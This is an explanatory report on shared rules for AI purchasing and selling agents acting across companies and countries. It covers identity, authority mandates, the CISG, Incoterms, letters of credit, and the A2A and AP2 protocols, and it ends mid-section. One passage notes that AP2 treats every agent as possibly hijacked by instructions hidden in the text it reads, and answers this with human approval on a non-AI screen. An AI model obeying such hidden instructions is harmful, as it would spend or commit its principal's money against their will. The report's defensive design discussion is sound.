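# Minimal interaction rules for AI agents acting across companies and jurisdictions

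## What has to be settled when two firms' AI agents make a deal?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending offers or making payments, without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and some have begun to let them buy and sell. When two companies' agents make a deal, the agents usually have different developers, and their owners may be subject to different countries' laws. Minimal interaction rules are the smallest set of shared rules that would let such agents deal with one another despite these differences. They would cover who is acting, what counts as a promise, who bears a loss and who settles disputes. The hope is that agents can trade without sharing values, as people with little in common have long done.

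An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and the counterparty is the principal on the other side of a deal. A protocol is a published set of message formats and steps that lets independently built systems work together, such as HTTPS, which secures traffic between browsers and websites.

Automated ordering is decades old. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) singles out the ability to adapt to under-specified instructions as what agents add. An ordinary reordering program buys a fixed part from a fixed supplier when stock runs low, so its owner can list in advance everything it might do. Nobody can write such a list for an agent told to get hinges for the spring range, because it may pick the supplier, the quantity and the price.

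### An order of hinges

Suppose a furniture maker in Germany needs 20,000 hinges. Its purchasing agent, which has a spending limit of 45,000 euros, finds the selling agent of a supplier in Vietnam, and the two agree on 2 euros a hinge, or 40,000 euros in total. The companies have never dealt with each other. Two clerks making the same deal by email would rely on letterheads, job titles and perhaps a phone call, and the agents need substitutes for these.

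The selling agent first receives a request for a quote under the German furniture maker's name, which anyone could have typed. The supplier needs to identify the company behind the agent, not just the software, because an AI agent isn't a legal entity and nobody can collect a debt from it. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which involves authenticating a legal identity and then tying it to the agent or its actions. The furniture maker also needs to know who the supplier is, and has more to lose if it pays first.

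Even if the request does come from the furniture maker, the seller still needs to know whether the furniture maker's agent may spend 40,000 euros. A mandate, which is a principal's signed, machine-readable statement of what its agent may do, would show this. But if it also shows the agent's 45,000-euro limit, the seller learns that the buyer can go up to 2.25 euros a hinge and could raise its price. The furniture maker would therefore rather prove that the order falls within the limit without revealing the limit.

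An agent's spending limit can also change during a negotiation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. Some days into a negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's own system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The mistake happened entirely within the buyer's company, but the seller now has an agreement and may already be acting on it.

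Next, the selling agent writes that it can do 20,000 hinges at 2 euros by 1 March. The firms need to agree on whether this is a binding promise or only a step in the negotiation. For that they need a rule of attribution, which determines whose act an agent's action legally counts as. They also need to mean the same thing by their words. 1 March could be the day the hinges leave Vietnam or the day they reach Germany. Reid and colleagues point out that a fixed message format doesn't solve this, since a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can carry a different meaning in each company. The mismatch goes unnoticed because each agent acts correctly on its own reading. One remedy they suggest is for both agents to send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits, so that the two firms can compare them.

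The firms also have to settle what happens if one of them breaks the promise. The hinges may come late or with the wrong screw holes, or the furniture maker may not pay for them. Either the supplier ships on trust or the buyer pays on trust, unless they use escrow, in which a third party or a piece of software holds the money until agreed conditions are met. In many companies a person would still handle the payment. *B2B Payments 2026*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that nearly three-quarters of businesses haven't automated supplier payments.

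A dispute between the firms could go to a German court, a Vietnamese court, an arbitrator or the marketplace where the agents met, and either country's law could govern the contract. Whoever decides will want evidence, but each firm keeps the record of what its agent did in its own systems, and the two records aren't linked unless the firms arranged this beforehand. Without linked records, both firms can sincerely claim that their agent acted correctly.

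### Rules of interaction and shared values

An interaction rule governs how parties deal with each other, rather than what they should want or value. "An offer lapses at the time stated in it" is an interaction rule. "Agents should aim for a fair price" is a value, and two firms could argue about it for years. Similarly, a rule that hinges must be made of the grade of steel named in the order leaves the buyer free to care about recycled steel or only about price, whereas a principle that buyers should prefer recycled steel takes that freedom away.

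Some cases fall between the two. Reid and colleagues list terms that firms could write into a shared agreement, including standards of conduct for bargaining. A ban on selling stock that doesn't exist looks like a rule of interaction. So does a ban on "unfair" bargaining, but whoever has to apply it may find that the parties never agreed on what is fair. Even the most minimal rules may favour some values over others.

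Chan and colleagues draw a related distinction between changing the agent itself and building systems outside it. They compare this to road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts shape what happens when drivers meet. They argue that training agents to behave well is useful but won't fully settle how agents from different makers interact. Their distinction concerns where a measure is applied, so it only partly matches the one between rules and values. For example, a marketplace could impose a value through an outside system that excludes every seller of non-recycled steel, and the furniture maker could train its own agent to follow a rule, such as respecting the expiry time of offers.

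One workable test for a minimal set of rules is to include a rule only if strangers' deals fail without it and parties with different aims can all follow it. A rule tying each agent to a company meets both conditions. The supplier has good reason not to ship 40,000 euros' worth of hinges to a buyer it can't trace, and both firms can follow the rule whatever their aims. Requiring both agents to run on the same AI model fails the first condition, because the deal can work without it. Requiring an equal division of the gains fails the second, because a firm set on the lowest possible price would have to give up its aim.

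It seems sensible to count a deal as failed if people have to take it over from the agents or if the buyer accepts a risk it can't estimate. Strictly speaking, few deals would fail, because the supplier could telephone Germany and ask for payment in advance, but that would lead to one of these two outcomes.

The test also excludes measures that one firm can adopt alone. Chan and colleagues observe that message protocols and agent IDs are useful only if other parties use or recognise them, while tools that let a person intervene in an agent's actions help even if few firms have them. The furniture maker, for example, can decide on its own that a manager must approve every order above 20,000 euros.

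### Where one firm's control ends

How much two firms need to agree on depends on what already binds them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. When the furniture maker's purchasing agent hands an invoice to its payments agent, the company sets both agents' permissions, can read both logs and can switch both agents off.

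Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with common rules. The organisations agree on these rules among themselves, or a mediating party such as a marketplace sets them. The rules are partly contractual, covering obligations, liability and disputes, and partly technical, including message formats and identity systems. Aviation has a similar arrangement. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies a framework for both.

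In open environments no central body governs. An agent meets counterparties for whom nobody vouches, and the default is distrust.

The hinge order could fall under either of the last two. If the firms have a standing supply agreement, or met on a marketplace whose terms both accepted, they are in a federated setting. If the purchasing agent found the supplier on the open internet, they are in an open one. Minimal interaction rules concern these two tiers, since a company can impose whatever rules it likes on its own agents. The open setting is harder because strangers have to adopt the rules voluntarily. An agent would have to connect to infrastructure that supports the common standard, find other agents that use it and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues judge the identity registries and reputation systems for this to be largely immature. They suggest that a cautious firm could instead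 restrict its agent to narrow goals and a short list of permitted actions, which gives up much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

Controlling its own agent well isn't enough for the furniture maker, partly because it can monitor only its own systems and can't see the design, settings or current state of the supplier's agent. It can test its agent against imitation selling agents, but the results will depend on how well it guessed what the supplier's agent is like. Some failures, like the two readings of "1 March", come from how the two agents interact and wouldn't show up in a test of either one alone.

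The company also can't undo a deal by itself. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, mechanisms for voiding or reversing an agent's actions, and consider them useful even if few adopt them. That seems right for a mistaken entry in the company's own records, but it is much less clear for an order on which the supplier has already started cutting steel. As Reid and colleagues describe it, reversal then depends on the counterparty's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the law, all of which move at human speed, while the agents may have made the commitment in seconds.

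### How much of this is happening

For part of their study, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about practice in mid-2026. They thank ten people by name for this, so the sample is small. They found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, even within a single organisation. Companies mostly ran agents for their own staff, on work that a person or a program could check, and limited outward-facing agents to narrow jobs such as extracting information from submitted documents. Deliberate links between different firms' agents are presumably rarer still.

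Companies already use AI agents for the buyer's side of deals like the hinge order. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators with their suppliers at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. Pactum supplies Walmart's negotiators, which work within set parameters. According to Reid and colleagues, a human still negotiates for the supplier. They describe using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system. Freight looks similar. HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates for companies including DHL, mostly with humans on the carriers' side.

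Better numbers exist for consumers, whose agents now buy from shops. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an estimate by Ndidi Oteh, the head of the consultancy Accenture Song, that agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. The payments company Adyen similarly put agents' share of what it processed at under 0.5%. Accertify, which works on fraud prevention, found that 55% of the online retailers in its sample had received orders from agents, but that agents made well under 1% of purchases.

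Agent-placed orders have grown steeply from this low base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers only orders on the fraud-prevention company's own network, put them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent-placed order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. This growth is compatible with the low figures above because agents placed almost no orders a year earlier.

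Forecasts are much higher than this. Oteh expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, yet in Accenture's own January 2026 survey of 25,590 consumers, only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reports a forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the 2026 Cyber Week. That figure can't refer to orders placed by agents, because if those are under 1% of the total, all sales that week would have to exceed $7.5 trillion. Forter distinguishes orders placed by an agent from sales in which AI played any part, and most of the large figures in circulation refer to the latter.

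Poor reliability may hold back AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Unresolved questions about accountability may also hold agents back. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) lists accountability and trust as unsolved issues.

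Even when an agent completes a purchase, there is usually no agent on the selling side. In the week of Black Friday, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. In early September, ordinary pages had accounted for only 15%. The change came with Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched that month and that soon placed about half of all agent orders. The fastest growth has therefore come through a route that needs no new agreement between the two sides, though the store must still tolerate the agent. Retailers differ on whether to do so. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October that Amazon blocks outside agents, while other retailers set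 different limits.

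## How have traders under different laws managed to deal with each other?

Firms have long bought from foreign sellers without knowing the sellers' law or waiting for the two countries to adopt the same law. A sale like the hinge order can use a treaty that fills gaps in the contract, standard terms that divide the cost and risk of the journey, and bank rules for payment. Each covers a small part of the deal and leaves the rest to the firms or to national law. Advocates of private rule-making often also cite the "law merchant" of medieval Europe, though most historians doubt that it existed in the form these advocates describe.

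### A treaty for sales of goods

If the furniture maker insists on German law and the supplier on Vietnamese law, the deal can stall over a clause that neither expects to use. The *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods* (CISG), a treaty published by the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2010), gives them rules that belong to neither side.

The CISG applies automatically when the two firms have their places of business in different countries that have joined it. UNCITRAL lists 97 parties, including Germany, where the treaty has been in force since 1991, and Vietnam, where it took effect in 2017. The hinge order therefore falls under the CISG even if neither agent mentions it. India and the UK haven't joined, so with a supplier there the treaty would apply only if the rules for choosing between national laws pointed to German law. The CISG excludes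 goods bought for household use, which make up most of what shoppers' agents now buy. It also excludes auctions, which could matter for marketplaces where agents bid against each other.

The part on making a contract reads almost like a message protocol. An offer must identify the goods, fix the quantity and price or a way to determine them, and show that the sender means to be bound if the other side accepts. Offers and acceptances take effect on arrival, so the contract exists when the acceptance arrives. Silence alone isn't acceptance. A reply that changes the price, payment, quality, quantity, delivery, liability or dispute terms is a counter-offer, even if its sender calls it an acceptance. A reply with smaller changes concludes the contract on the changed terms unless the other side promptly objects.

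The selling agent's message about 20,000 hinges at 2 euros by 1 March is definite enough to be an offer. It's less clear that "can do" shows an intention to be bound. Under article 8, the sender's actual intention counts if the recipient knew it or couldn't have missed it. Otherwise, the message is read as a reasonable person of the same kind as the recipient would have understood it. It's unclear who that person should be when the recipient is an AI agent, though a purchasing clerk seems the natural choice.

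The CISG answers the question about 1 March. Unless the parties agree on another place, a seller whose goods have to travel delivers them by handing them to the first carrier, so 1 March would be the date for the handover in Vietnam. The risk of loss normally passes to the buyer then too. If the container falls into the sea a week later, the furniture maker still owes 40,000 euros.

Now suppose the hinges arrive with the wrong screw holes. The buyer must inspect them as soon as is practicable and tell the supplier what is wrong within a reasonable time, or it generally loses its claim. It may then demand repair, if that is reasonable, or cut the price in proportion to the lost value:

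reduced price = agreed price × (value of the goods delivered ÷ value of goods that match the contract)

If good hinges would be worth 2 euros each on the day of delivery and the misdrilled ones are worth 1.50, the furniture maker owes 30,000 euros. The furniture maker can cancel the contract over the defect only if the breach is "fundamental", which roughly means that the breach foreseeably deprives the buyer of most of what it was entitled to expect. If the hinges never arrive, the furniture maker can set a reasonable extra period for delivery and cancel if they still haven't come by the end of it. If it then has to pay another supplier 2.30 euros a hinge, it can claim the 6,000-euro difference, plus other losses that the first supplier could have foreseen.

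The CISG does not cover whether a contract is valid or who owns the goods (Article 4), and it has no rules on an agent's authority. National law therefore determines what happens when a purchasing agent closes a deal above a limit that its company has just lowered, although a newer UN model law on automated contracting addresses part of this issue.

The drafters also worked around differences that they couldn't remove. Courts in some countries readily order a seller to hand over the promised goods, while courts elsewhere prefer to award money. Article 28 lets each court follow its own practice. Countries could also join with reservations, and one of these affects the hinge order. The CISG normally lets firms make a contract in any form, even by word of mouth. United Nations' *Viet Nam* (2015), the official notice of Vietnam's accession, records its declaration that this freedom doesn't apply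 where a party has its place of business in Vietnam. The firms can't waive that by agreement, so they should assume that they need a written contract. The treaty's 1980 definition of writing mentions only telegrams and telexes. Stored text messages between agents very probably qualify, but a phone deal between two voice agents might not.

Even this limited agreement took half a century. UNCITRAL's explanatory note, *CISG* (2013), dates the first work on a uniform sales law to 1930 and the treaty's adoption to 1980. Firms accept the treaty partly because article 6 lets them exclude it or change almost any of its rules. They have to do so explicitly, and writing "German law governs" usually isn't enough, because the treaty is part of German law.

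Article 7 tells whoever interprets the CISG to have regard to "the observance of good faith in international trade", a phrase whose meaning is much less certain than the rest of the treaty. Read literally, it guides judges and puts no duty on buyers and sellers. On a broader reading, good faith is a general principle of the treaty, so buyers and sellers must observe it too. The split partly follows legal tradition, since German law has a general duty of good faith and English law traditionally doesn't. If the furniture maker's agent kept the supplier's agent bargaining for days, with no intention of buying, to collect price information for use against a rival, the supplier would have no complaint under the CISG on the literal reading but might have one on the broader reading.

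### Three letters for cost and risk

Firms usually replace the CISG's default rule on delivery with an Incoterm, one of the standard trade terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private business organisation. The 2020 edition has eleven terms, each a three-letter code that the parties follow with the name of a place. The choice of term changes who arranges and pays for transport, when the risk passes to the buyer, and what a delivery date refers to.

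| Term in the order | Who pays for the main journey | When the buyer takes on the risk | What happens by 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Haiphong (free carrier) | The furniture maker | On handover to its carrier in Haiphong | Handover in Haiphong |
| CIP Hamburg (carriage and insurance paid to) | The supplier, who also buys insurance | On handover to the first carrier in Vietnam | Handover in Vietnam |
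| DDP Stuttgart (delivered duty paid) | The supplier, who also pays import duty | When the hinges are ready for unloading in Stuttgart | Arrival in Stuttgart |

A price of two euros a hinge means something very different under FCA than under DDP, so an agent that compares quotes without checking the term will compare them wrongly. CIP is the easiest of these terms to misread, because the supplier pays for transport as far as Hamburg but the furniture maker bears the risk from Vietnam onwards. A shared code removes the ambiguity only if both agents know what it means, name the place precisely and use the same edition.

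Incoterms do not cover ownership, how the buyer pays or remedies for a breach. Because they cover so little, two firms can use them under almost any national law.

### Payment against documents

Besides escrow, firms that don't want to ship or pay on trust can use a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents. The usual rules for letters of credit are ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), or UCP 600. According to ICC's *Banking commission approves revised rules on documentary credits* (2006), ICC first issued such rules in 1933 to overcome conflicts between national laws, and its banking commission approved the current version by 91 votes to 0. No state imposes the rules, and they bind the parties to a letter of credit only if its text refers to them.

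The furniture maker first asks its bank to issue a credit for 40,000 euros in the supplier's favour. The credit has an expiry date and lists the documents that the supplier must present, perhaps an invoice, a transport document, an insurance document and a certificate from an inspection company. Once the credit is issued, nobody can cancel or amend it without the supplier's agreement. A bank in Vietnam checks that the credit appears authentic and forwards it to the supplier. That bank may also add its own promise to pay, which helps a supplier that would rather have a claim against a bank at home.

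The supplier then ships the hinges, collects the papers and normally has 21 days from shipment to present them. The bank has up to five banking days to compare them with the credit. If they match, it must pay. Otherwise it can refuse, but it has to send a single notice listing every discrepancy within those five days. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer object. After paying, the German bank recovers the money from the furniture maker and passes on the documents.

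Nobody at the bank inspects the hinges, because under Article 5 of UCP 600 "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". A bank employee in Frankfurt can't judge screw holes but can check whether a certificate has the right name and date. The rule also protects the supplier. If a complaint about quality could stop the payment, the supplier would again depend on the buyer's goodwill, and a buyer that regrets its order can usually find something to complain about. Under a letter of credit, the firms can still argue about the hinges, but the supplier has the money during the dispute.

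The buyer protects itself mainly by choosing which documents the credit requires. A condition such as "the hinges must be of good quality" is useless, because banks disregard any condition for which the credit doesn't name a document. Requiring an inspection certificate works better, provided the inspector is honest, since the bank isn't liable if the certificate is false.

Courts have backed this separation of payment from performance. Flint (2019), in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC*, cites *O'Meara*, a 1925 New York decision that required a bank to pay on matching documents even if it had reasonable doubts about the quality of the goods.

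Outright fraud may be grounds for stopping payment. *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), another New York case, concerned a shipment of bristles from Lucknow in India. The buyer alleged that the seller had filled the crates with cow hair and rubbish and then obtained papers describing bristles. The bank presenting the papers argued that only the documents concerned it, but the court let the buyer's case go ahead. Crates deliberately filled with scrap metal might therefore stop payment, though the wrong screw holes wouldn't, because they would only be a breach of contract.

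UCP 600 contains no fraud exception, so this protection comes from national law and varies with it. New York's exception, set out in New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), covers forged or materially fraudulent documents and payments that would help the seller commit a material fraud. Nevada's *NRS 104.5109*, which follows the same model text, generally lets a bank acting in good faith decide whether to pay, and allows a court to forbid payment. It also protects some innocent parties, such as a second bank that has already paid out in good faith. *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud Required* compares what different legal systems count as enough fraud.

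UCP 600 also gives vague words fixed meanings, which would suit AI agents. "On or about" a date covers the five days on either side of it. "About" allows 10% more or less, so "about 20,000 hinges" means 18,000 to 22,000. Banks ignore "prompt" and "immediately".

Even rules this precise need people to maintain them. GTR's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision* reported in 2026 that 21 of ICC's national committees, including those of Germany, Japan and the UK, had rejected a new edition, while those of China, France and Singapore wanted one. Florian Witt, who chairs the banking commission, said the rules hadn't changed but people had more questions about them, partly because war now affects important trading regions. An article in ICC's digital library attributes many of the recurring problems to conflicting requirements and unclear terms that people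 write into the credits. Agents that draft their own conditions could easily add to these problems.

### Did medieval merchants have a law of their own?

The CISG needed governments, and UCP 600 needed an organisation of banks and businesses. The law merchant story is attractive because it seems to show traders managing without either. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, breaks the story into three claims, which are that medieval commercial law was the same everywhere, that it was independent of other legal and political authorities, and that it grew out of custom. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, quotes an especially strong version from the economist Bruce Benson, who held that a "privately produced, privately adjudicated and privately enforced body of law" governed almost every aspect of European commerce for centuries. Writers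 on internet commerce later took up the idea.

Some evidence supports this view. Benson (2010) points to documents from Genoa in which many of the merchants' rules on credit, partnership and transport were fully developed by 1180. Among the Maghribi traders of the Islamic world, one angry merchant wrote that a business associate's actions were "not those of a merchant", which suggests a shared sense of proper conduct. But historians accept that merchants had customs and deny only that these added up to one law across Europe, which evidence from Genoa or from one trading community can't establish.

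The rebuttal draws on court records and merchants' own books. According to Kadens, the phrase "law merchant" first appears in the late thirteenth century, only in England, and refers mainly to procedure in certain courts. An English royal charter of 1303 promised merchants speedy justice under the law merchant, yet it required contract disputes to be settled by the customs of the fair or town where the parties made the deal. Kadens also searched merchants' manuals in six languages and found none that set out a body of customary sales law for long-distance traders.

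*From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (Sachs 2005) uses the court rolls of the medieval fair at St. Ives in England, the most extensive that survive from the period. Local authorities had substantial control over merchants at the fair, and commercial rules varied considerably between towns and fairs. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012) finds that traders often sued each other in the fair courts, which were official local tribunals with formal procedures.

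Dyble's history helps explain how the idea of the law merchant grew. William Mitchell made the modern case for it in a prize-winning student essay of 1903, but he conceded that the rules were vague and sometimes varied in important ways. In 1961 the jurist Clive Schmitthoff described a "truly international" body of custom while trying to bring together lawyers from both sides of the Cold War. Later writers used the idea for their own purposes.

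The historians seem to have the stronger case about uniform law, but that doesn't settle how far trade can work without the state. *One More Time With Feeling*, a defence of the law merchant, disputes the objection that private arbitration always works in the "shadow of the state". Today the state clearly supports arbitration, since national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards under a treaty, the New York Convention. A game-theoretic model of the law merchant, reviewed by Almendares (2025) in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, assumes there is no effective enforcement, and its logic doesn't depend on the medieval facts.

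Kadens (2012) argues in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* that medieval merchants did not need a transnational law because intermediaries such as brokers helped them trade under local customs. By analogy, the furniture maker's agent might not need to know anything about Vietnamese business practice if it deals through a marketplace whose operator does.

### What still works at machine speed

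The CISG, Incoterms and UCP 600 are narrow, and firms can exclude them, change them or not adopt them. They offer ready-made terms and attach consequences to events that are fairly easy to check, such as the arrival of a message or the handover of a container. None of them requires a German and a Vietnamese firm to agree on what a fair price is. However, all of them developed among people who took days to answer and could turn to banks and courts.

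Standard trade terms should carry over to AI agents most easily. An agent can read "FCA Haiphong, Incoterms 2020" as well as a clerk can, and it can include the term in every quote.

Formal triggers also suit software, which can compare an invoice with a letter of credit in seconds. GTR reports that vendors already promote AI for such checks. But faster communication removes some useful delays. Under the CISG, a firm can withdraw its acceptance if the withdrawal arrives no later than the acceptance. A phone call could arrive before a letter sent earlier, but a later withdrawal can't arrive in time if the acceptance is delivered instantly. If an offer sets no time for acceptance, the time allowed depends partly on how fast the parties communicate, so between agents it might be minutes. A selling agent could avoid this uncertainty by stating an expiry time. But under article 16, a fixed time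 for acceptance can make the offer irrevocable, so the supplier couldn't revoke it even if the price of steel jumped before that time.

Fast payment would weaken the fraud exception in particular. Buckley and Gao's *The Development of the Fraud Rule in Letter of Credit Law* explains that the rule can stop a payment only if someone establishes the fraud before the money goes out. The buyer has a small chance to discover a fraud and reach a judge during the bank's five days, but almost none if a program releases 40,000 euros as soon as it receives matching documents. Designers could add a waiting period, but an honest supplier would then wait longer for its money.

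Companies can also still opt out of the CISG, but someone has to decide to do so. An agent that closes hundreds of deals a day might accept a clause excluding the CISG in some of them without anyone at the company noticing. It would be safer for the company to decide once and write its choice into the agent's instructions.

Rules can be narrow in scope whatever the speed of trade, but someone else has to handle what they leave out. Under the CISG, a national court decides whether a contract is valid and what "reasonable" or "fundamental" means in a particular case. A lawsuit abroad over 40,000 euros' worth of hinges is unattractive but possible. If the same agents made a thousand orders of 40 euros each, neither firm would sue over any one of them, and a bank would be unlikely to examine the papers for each by hand.

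## What do today's agent protocols settle, and what do they leave open?

If an order is too small for anyone to sue over, the two firms depend mostly on what their agents' messages establish at the time. No single protocol covers the whole hinge order. The furniture maker's agent would use one to reach its own company's software, another to talk to the supplier's agent, a third to prove that someone approved the purchase, and others to check out and pay. Together, these protocols carry messages and prove approval well, but they do much less to establish what the order means and almost nothing to determine who bears a loss.

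### From agent card to finished task

The purchasing agent first has to check how many hinges are in stock, probably through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools such as databases. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. According to the July version's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, replacing the opening handshake used in earlier versions. A request also names the tool it calls, so the furniture maker can let its agent check stock but not place orders. The agent needs a different protocol to bargain, because tools can't do that.

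Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers dealings between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, has hosted it since August 2026. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), agents are opaque to each other. The purchasing agent sees a description of the supplier's agent, a task number and the task's progress, but not the agent's model, tools or plans. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and had a small update in May. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* show business software still targeting 1.0.0 in November.

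The description is called an agent card, and it is a file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what it must contain:

- the agent's name, description and version
- the addresses and message formats through which others can reach it
- its technical capabilities, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- its skills, each with an ID, a name, a description and tags.

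The fields for the login methods, the signature and the organisation that provides the agent are all optional. A card for "Hinge Sales Agent" can therefore be valid without naming the Vietnamese company.

If the supplier does sign its card, its software first puts the contents into a standard order and spacing, then signs the result with a private key. The purchasing agent repeats the first step, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature, which fails if even one character has changed. This guards against an attacker who copies a genuine card and changes only the address that receives the orders. But anyone can create a key, so the furniture maker still has to decide whether to trust the key's owner. As Ghumare notes, signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish the identity of whoever signed it.

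The purchasing agent doesn't need a card because it makes the request. It identifies itself by logging in. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that this usually means someone has registered the agent with each business partner in advance. Companies dealing with each other for the first time won't have registered each other's agents.

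Once connected, the purchasing agent sends a message asking for a price on 20,000 hinges. The supplier's agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own ID. The task can be submitted, in progress, or paused because the supplier's agent needs an authorisation or more information, such as the screw-hole pattern. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Until then, the purchasing agent can ask for updates, keep a connection open or give an address for notifications. The supplier's agent returns the result, perhaps a quote in a PDF, as an "artifact". A2A doesn't allow further messages to a task that has ended, so a counter-offer to a finished quote needs a new task, which the agents can link to the old one.

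These states describe the progress of work and have no legal meaning. "Completed" could mean that the quote is ready, that the supplier has accepted the order or that the hinges have shipped, depending on what the supplier's programmers chose to treat as one task. Cancelling a task is a request for the supplier's agent to stop working. The request may fail, and it doesn't settle whether the buyer can get out of a contract.

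The messages are also weak evidence. AGNTCY's list of the fields in an A2A message includes no signature. Encryption and login protect the messages in transit, but afterwards each firm has only its own log to show what the other's agent wrote.

A2A's pause for authorisation comes closest to dealing with authority. The supplier's agent could stop until someone at the furniture maker approves the order. If the purchasing agent is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The working draft, as AGNTCY quotes it, "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval. Under the draft, an approval given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task, but the two firms otherwise have to work out for themselves what an approval covers and how long it lasts.

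### What the signatures in AP2 prove

For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) fills part of this gap. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the payment network and the seller's payment processor. These replace the "intent" and "cart" mandates described in early accounts such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

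AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking agents with instructions hidden in the text they read. A person approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by software without AI, and ordinary code also checks the mandates.

If a purchasing manager is present, the hinge order goes as follows:

1. The agents put together the order, and the supplier signs a checkout for 20,000 hinges at 2 euros each.
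2. The purchasing agent drafts both mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the manager, who approves them with a fingerprint, say.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates. Each contains a hash of the supplier's checkout, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The purchasing agent sends the supplier the token and the checkout mandate. The supplier compares the mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate.
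6. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If nobody will be present, the manager signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of naming one order. They might allow three suppliers, two models of hinge, a quantity of 20,000 and a price of up to 45,000 euros. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish, and the samples in its documentation last one hour.

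The agent then finds a suitable offer, uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that order, and presents them along with the open ones. The supplier checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate, and the credential provider does the same for the payment mandate. If the supplier's software can't check one of the limits, the supplier may ask for a person's approval instead. To prevent double spending, the agent can't use the same open mandate for another order unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed.

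The signatures prove different things:

| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's, on the checkout | The supplier put forward these goods at this price | That it has the hinges |
| Manager's, on closed mandates | The manager approved this order | That the manager may commit the company |
| Manager's, on open mandates | The manager approved these limits | That the manager would have chosen this order |
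| Agent's, on closed mandates | Software holding the named key chose this order | That it was the best offer |
| Supplier's and processor's, on receipts | They accepted the mandates and the payment | That the hinges left Vietnam |

The manager's signature can prove less than it appears to. In one version of AP2, the manager signs with a credential from an outside issuer that the supplier trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the manager's behalf, and the supplier has to trust that this company asked the manager first. AP2 also defines the user as a human, and none of its mandate fields shows that this human is authorized to spend 40,000 euros of an employer's money.

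AP2 partly solves the problem of keeping the spending limit secret. The 45,000-euro maximum is in the payment mandate, which doesn't normally go to the seller. The agent presents the mandate only after the seller has signed a price. However, a seller that acts as its own payment processor could see the limit and remember it for the next order.

AP2's limits suit retail purchases better than supply contracts. For checkouts, AP2 defines limits on the sellers and the items. For payments, it defines eight, including limits on the amount, the payee and the payment date. None covers the delivery date, the grade of steel or the Incoterm. Quantities must match exactly, so a manager can't ask for "about 20,000" hinges, although a letter of credit allows such wording. Firms can define new limits, but if a seller's software doesn't recognise a limit, the seller must treat it as failed. This rule is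 safe, but a manager who adds "delivery by 1 March" may have no supplier whose agent can take the order.

### Checkout and payment

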